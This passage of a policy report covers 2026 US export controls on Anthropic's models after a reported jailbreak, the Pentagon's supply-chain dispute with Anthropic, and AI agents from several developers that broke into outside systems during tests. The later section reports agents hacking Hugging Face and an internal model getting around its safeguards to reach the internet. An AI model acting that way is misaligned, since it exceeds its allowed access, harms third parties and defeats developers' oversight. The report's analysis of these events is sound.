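David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, gave the fullest account of the government's side. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post of 13 June. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way around the barriers separating the consumer model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei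 refused. Sacks thought it inconsistent for a company that called itself safety-minded, and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, to call the jailbreak minor. He based his account on what he had heard from people inside and outside government and believed to be true.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had given only verbal evidence, that the flaws the model had identified were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company thought that developers probably could not yet make any model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

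Both sides agree that officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal and that Anthropic provided neither that afternoon, but they disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the first warning was the call with the 90-minute deadline.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same problems to other models. It says that older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same demonstration. These were the company's own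 tests, and it had a great deal of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

The jailbreak can't fully explain the order, though, because it concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Officials must have been worried about who those partners were, or what else might happen to the model. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms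 company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecoms firm quickly when the government asked.

Tom's Hardware also relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Such access would fit the military intelligence rule much better than a jailbreak would. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak.

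Some people saw the order as revenge. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been fighting over a contract since the winter, and several of Trump's technology advisers had publicly attacked the company. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme hawkishness (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Ball also pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the British from using American models.

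Anthropic says that American officials helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. The government still learned of the problem from a private company, two days after the model's public release. The warning reached the cabinet because that company's chief executive was already on the phone.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build, but they eventually accepted much less.

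On 26 June Lutnick wrote a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a product reaching someone who isn't allowed to have it. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

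The main technical change was a new classifier trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also interrupts more harmless programming work than before. Anthropic doesn't report retraining the underlying model, and says it had never considered the model to be the problem.

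The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale to score jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Such a scale might have prevented the argument in June, because the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak was serious.

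The withdrawal was conditional. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to consider "reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The government therefore gained influence over the company's next models, through an agreement with Anthropic rather than a new law.

### What stopped and what continued

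The order was in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, records the same dates in *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). The order's effects varied by person and activity.

| | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 for the public | Off | Off | On worldwide |
| Mythos 5 for selected US organisations | Off | On | On |
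| Mythos 5 for foreign partners | Off | Off | Under discussion with the government |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed for both models | Exempt for Mythos 5 | No licence needed |
| Anthropic's American staff | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Training new models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

There is no public sign that Anthropic stopped a training run. Lutnick's letter controlled the transfer of two finished models and didn't mention making others. The company's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. Anthropic also had to train the new classifier to get the order lifted.

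Research inside Anthropic probably did suffer. Axios reports that many of the company's foreign-born workers need its models to do their jobs, and those the rule counted as foreign could not lawfully use the two best models for at least two weeks. Neither of Anthropic's statements gives an estimate of the delay, but it can't have been very long, because the company has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2*).

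BIS might slow training directly with a harsher letter that required a licence before foreign staff could work on a model still in development. The developer would then have to take many of its researchers off the project. But export law would still let a team of Americans carry on, and the researchers taken off the project might continue the work elsewhere. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China.

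The order also didn't make the ability to find software flaws scarcer. Officials left other companies' models alone because those models didn't reach the level of Mythos, one official told Axios. But if Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted to repeat what the Amazon researchers had done could still use those models to do it.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler way to review new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says in its opening section that the administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means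 of attack, and most of it concerns protecting computer networks.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The three agencies also decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers of such models could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorize licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or distributing models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) questions how voluntary the arrangement would feel, because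 it combines secret benchmarks with a review period run by the government.

The 30 days begin after training, when a developer has a model ready to share. A review at this stage can find a dangerous ability before the public gets it and give hospitals or banks time to repair their systems, but it can't prevent the model from developing that ability.

The administration finalised the details in August but had not released them by 10 September, when CBS News reported on the delay in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

 

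The framework's text was still not public by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that outsiders couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The last of these questions came from a real dispute. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior official told Politico this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

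### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's main civilian tester of AI models. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to demand access or block a release. In June it tested both the original Fable 5 safeguards, which had prompted the shutdown, and the changed version. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

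CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year. If each technical employee costs $250,000 with overheads, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its latest funding round, 6,500 times as much. Britain's institute has had around £66 million a year, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government body of its kind. The White House was asking companies to withhold their models from this better-funded institute until American testers had finished.

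A centre this small depends on the companies it examines. Anthropic's June promises included lending staff and a "significant compute allocation" to the government for testing. This is a sensible way to get the work done, but a company can withdraw the computers and experts it lends, and it knows far more about the model than the people checking it.

CAISI's small size matters less for hacking than for other dangers, because the executive order gave the classified benchmark to agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), which has far more money and many skilled hackers. But the NSA also attacks foreign networks, so it has little reason to want to stop everyone from building models that can hack.

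### Whether this amounts to licensing

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI said it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved. It said the administration had requested this. The company expected to release the model more broadly within weeks and said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

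In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. One of them said future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report.

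The denial is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Secretary's account. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The official may have meant only that no law requires approval. The executive order does not require it, but the letter of 12 June imposed a licence requirement.

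The consequences of refusing a government request matter more than whether the request is called voluntary. On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic declined, and officials imposed the licence requirement that afternoon. Other developers will remember this when they receive a voluntary request. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not want to cross the White House. That description seems right for the most capable closed models.

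An ordinary licensing law would publish its criteria, set deadlines for decisions and let a company appeal. In the 1990s a federal judge faulted the encryption rules for lacking these protections. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. Such a law would be easier for companies to accept and probably harder for officials to abuse. It would also bind the government, which may be one reason the administration prefers private requests.

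Even a proper licensing requirement for releases would not restrict development, and political pressure was already towards looser rules. On 17 July, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic five weeks earlier, wrote that getting bogged down "is how you lose the AI race."

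## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order took two models away from Anthropic's customers. Months earlier, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been pressing Anthropic to allow freer use of its models than the company would accept. If the military ends up owning every powerful technology, or at least deciding how people use it, it should have won this dispute easily.

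### One supplier

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later built Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Fortune had counted Claude as one of a few models cleared for classified networks, so the Pentagon may have had other cleared models that it hardly used.

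Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the ruling, Anthropic trains the model and hands over a finished copy. The company then can't see what the military asks the model, and can't change it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new model and decide when to install it. In practice, the military controls its copy of Claude but can't make new models itself.

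The contract allowed the military to use that copy for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit.

### Two conditions

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". According to New York Times reporting summarised by Hindustan Times, Anthropic eventually cut 25 pages of restrictions to two conditions: no domestic surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons.

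Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was too unreliable to choose whom to kill, given how serious a mistake would be. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Government agencies can already buy many kinds of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could combine the data into profiles of almost everyone.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier setting the limit at all. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Michael also complained that Anthropic had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

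The department has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know beforehand what a tool will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. But the department could have addressed that concern by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

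### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

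Judge Lin found it hard to believe both threats, because a company can't easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The threats could both make sense if officials needed Claude and resented depending on it.

Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. On Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, but he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it didn't help. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. His department completed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

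The State Department, the Treasury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other agencies complied within days by dropping or barring Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

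### Laws for buying things

Hegseth used two laws that let the government refuse a supplier and threatened to use a third that lets it demand supplies.

| Law | The problem Congress had in mind | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2011) | Adversaries sabotaging military computer systems | Exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) | Security risks in the technology agencies buy | Exclude a supplier's products, including those that contractors use in government work |
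| Defense Production Act (1950) | Shortages of military goods in the Korean War | Put its own orders first, allocate scarce materials and pay for new production |

A company excluded under either supply-chain law can keep training models and selling them to other customers, as Anthropic did, because neither law bans a product. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic went much further, but the government conceded in court that no statute authorised it.

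Under the Defense Production Act, an official can attach a priority rating to an order, and the company must accept it and fill it before other customers' orders. This might not have worked on Anthropic. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Forcing Anthropic to train a different model without Claude's tendency to refuse some requests would have been an even bigger step. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court considered these questions.

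The Act's power to allocate materials comes closest to a power to stop an activity. During the Korean War, officials used it to restrict civilian use of metals such as copper and aluminium so that arms factories could have them. A president might similarly try to keep AI chips from a company. But the allocation would have to promote national defence, and the obvious way to do that is to send the chips to a military AI project. President Truman likewise seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running through a strike, under a claim of inherent power that the Supreme Court rejected.

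### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because different courts review the two supply-chain laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and in August she ruled them illegal. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

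The government had little evidence. Its entire rationale was a four-page memo that Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. Once Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, the government dropped that argument and said the company might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. In the order, Lin also pointed out that § 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms isn't committing sabotage.

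The appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached a different result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation in a two-to-one decision.

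The crucial difference was in the wording. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, so the majority didn't need to find that Anthropic was hostile. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself constrain military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had since worked with it to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law, too, required malicious intent.

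On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has overturned pro-government rulings by its own panels in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to rehear this case based on that record (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

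If the ruling stands, the government will have a strong tool for making American AI companies drop restrictions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the ruling could apply to any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. This would help a government that wanted fewer safeguards on military AI, but would do little to help it stop a company from building a model.

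### The ban and its exceptions

Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models during the legal dispute. The military used them in the Iran war even after the contract talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth's six-month phase-out allowed this, so he evidently didn't consider Claude dangerous enough to remove immediately.

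In mid-July the Air Force told many of the biggest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now. A New York Times report, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), describes this as an example of the confusion AI has caused among national security agencies. The Air Force may also have reversed itself out of legal caution, since the courts had not yet ruled and the new guidance could change with the outcome.

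The NSA is a clearer case of dependence. It belongs to the Defense Department, yet it had permission to keep using Mythos on an experimental basis. Senior NSA officials argued that repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. The agency was also looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

A senior official who had recently left the government told the Times that shutting down this work would have been "unilateral disarmament", an arms control term for giving up a weapon while the other side keeps its own. Foreign hackers would still be looking for flaws in American systems, perhaps soon with a similar Chinese model, and the NSA would have lost its best means of finding those flaws first. It would also have lost a way into other countries' networks. This is a serious argument, and it applies equally to later models.

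Ordinary military work was easier to move. By September, Michael said, about 90% of classified work had gone to other suppliers, and some soldiers preferred the newer models from OpenAI and xAI. In November he said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits sound much like the two that got Anthropic blacklisted, but they may be weaker in practice, depending on how the contracts define their terms and who decides whether the military has broken the limits.

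### Who pays for research

The Pentagon buys frontier models because it no longer pays for most advanced research. In 1964 the federal government funded about two-thirds of American research and development, by the National Science Foundation's count. By 2022 its share was about 18%, and business funded roughly three-quarters. The Congressional Research Service has estimated that US military research made up 36% of the world's research spending in 1960. That share had fallen below 4% by 2019 because other research spending had grown enormously, not because the military's had collapsed.

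The gap is wider still in AI. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in the 2025 fiscal year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent around $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, more than 200 times as much, with a large part going to data centres. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, most of it for drones. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares in November 2026. That is six times the Pentagon's 2026 request.

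These figures aren't strictly comparable. The companies' spending includes warehouses and offices, and some military AI work may be funded through secret budgets. But secret spending would have to be many times the public figure to come close to what the companies spend. Some staff also have weaker AI tools at work than they can buy for themselves. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems, which didn't allow staff to build AI agents, could be done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription.

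The United States could afford to close the gap if Congress chose to, since its defence budget is many hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It would still have to get the chips and hire the researchers, most of whom work for the companies. The quickest way to do both would be to take over a company. The government would then own a frontier developer and have strong reasons to keep it running.

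### A company the state could punish but not replace

One reading of the dispute is that the state is as powerful as people assume. Within days, it drove an important American company out of much of the federal government and frightened its customers, using a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. It did this based on a four-page memo, and an appeals court upheld part of the action. Other developers now know they could face similar treatment if they refuse the Pentagon.

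On the second, officials needed the company they were punishing. They threatened to compel it to supply them, kept negotiating after designating it a threat, used its model in a war and let the NSA keep Mythos. The punishment also didn't cripple Anthropic, partly because of Judge Lin's injunction. On 3 December the administration met Anthropic and five other companies to discuss safety controls under its voluntary AI accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials meet with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

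Both readings are partly right, because the military depends on the industry more than on any one company. The military could punish Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to take over most of the work. It made an exception where no rival had an equally good model, as with Mythos. A halt would apply to every developer at once, so the military would have no substitute.

If training halted, the models the military already has would keep working as before, so the halt would do little harm at first. But Michael argued for using several suppliers on the grounds that relying on one would have hurt American troops if its model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". Someone who thinks that way will see every cancelled model as a loss that grows with each month China keeps training new ones.

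Dependence therefore makes the agencies whose advice would matter most, including the NSA, less willing to halt AI development. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has said it would not be misplaced to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". That comparison is as likely to make a government want those capabilities as to make it give them up. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Michael said in June that he was worried about companies releasing "cyber weapons" such as Mythos. He asked the companies to be "careful and thoughtful".

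## AI agents that broke out of tests, and who stopped the training

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 tested two of the conditions for a halt, detection and will. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. During tests, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers. Several training runs then stopped or started late.

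### Who noticed

In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a library of open models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability |
| About 14 July | Hugging Face detects an intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly |
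| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |

The detection date comes from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and most of the other dates come from OpenAI's incident report and press coverage of it. The victim noticed the attack first, and OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own test. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an August op-ed on Rep. Lieu's website, complains that the models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

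Federal officials could read about the break-in from 16 July, but OpenAI couldn't have told them before 20 July that its agents were behind it. Reporting laws would not have helped much. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. It mostly defines these as incidents that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe, so the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified.

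Other developers discovered or disclosed similar incidents only after someone prompted them. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. The oldest incident dated from April and had gone unreported for about three months. KTVU reports that Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Meta blamed a break-in by its Muse model on an outside firm's misconfigured test.

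In late September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The lab could not confidently say whose agents they were, though their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents.

Companies, a newspaper and a research lab revealed these cases, and no government is known to have detected any of them first. Yet they were relatively easy to detect, because the agents left traces on other people's computers. A dangerous model that stayed inside its developer's data centre would leave no such traces, so officials would depend on the developer to tell them about it.

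### What the companies stopped

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

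OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models. An internal model had got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The Associated Press reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

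News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised concerns, and the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests. The decision stopped the model's release but not its development, since OpenAI had already trained it and still had the weights.

Dario Amodei announced the latest delay on 30 November, saying Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company wanted time to strengthen security and improve the model's alignment, or how well it acts in line with human values and intentions. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety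 and security work and more than 100 others would follow. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

No government is known to have ordered any of these stops. The companies describe them as their own decisions, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the latest one. Officials may have applied pressure privately, as they had in June over the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the President was publicly arguing against a slowdown.

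The Commerce Department issued its June order against Anthropic within about a day of hearing about a jailbreak that had apparently harmed nobody. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into another American company, and no similar order followed. The difference may be partly legal, because the June order restricted foreigners' access to a product, whereas OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test. But officials had stretched export law in June, and there is no sign that they looked for a way to stop OpenAI.

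The pauses show that stopping a training run is technically easy. Developers save copies of the weights at regular intervals, so they can interrupt a run and resume it later, losing little except time. In each of these cases, the company decided how long to pause.

### The American government's response

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

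The day before, executives of six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it has no legal force. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its voluntary commitments.

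Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement carried by CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors will therefore start work more than five months after the Hugging Face attack. No milestone in the statement requires a company to stop training if its auditor finds a problem.

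Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which he said would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. The other leaders include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

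The force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, a deadline of about 1 February 2027 if the count began with Clayton's appointment. Its charter, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, calls for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", which excludes a new legal power to stop training. At its first meeting the force set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, and left the President's science council to study the risks (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*).

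Clayton compared his approach to the early days of flying, when, he said, the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time" (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Aviation is an awkward example for an opponent of a pause, because airlines cannot fly an airliner until the government approves its design, and regulators can ground it afterwards, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. No American regulator has comparable authority over AI models.

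### Whether a halt would hand the lead to China

Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." He reasoned that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries, while leading would make the country better able to deal with them. He told CNBC that he rejected a pause because other countries would not stop. Truman had accepted much the same argument about the hydrogen bomb. Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, though his government had just agreed to set up an incident hotline with China.

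The argument depends on two claims: that Chinese companies would keep going if American ones stopped, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than continuing the race. The first is probably true if the United States halts alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which suggests Washington would have little time. The second claim is persuasive if the danger is an enemy with better weapons, but much weaker if the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, because by winning the race the United States would only lose control sooner than China.

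Amodei accepts much of Clayton's argument. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But he thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead, because tighter limits on China's access to chips and foreign data centres would widen that lead, and American companies could use some of the extra time to work on safety. According to The National, he wants Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act for this purpose.

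One of his proposals shows what such a slowdown might cost. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The aim is to keep people involved as AI takes over more of the work of AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. Researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days sets the work back by

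w × (1 − 1/s) days

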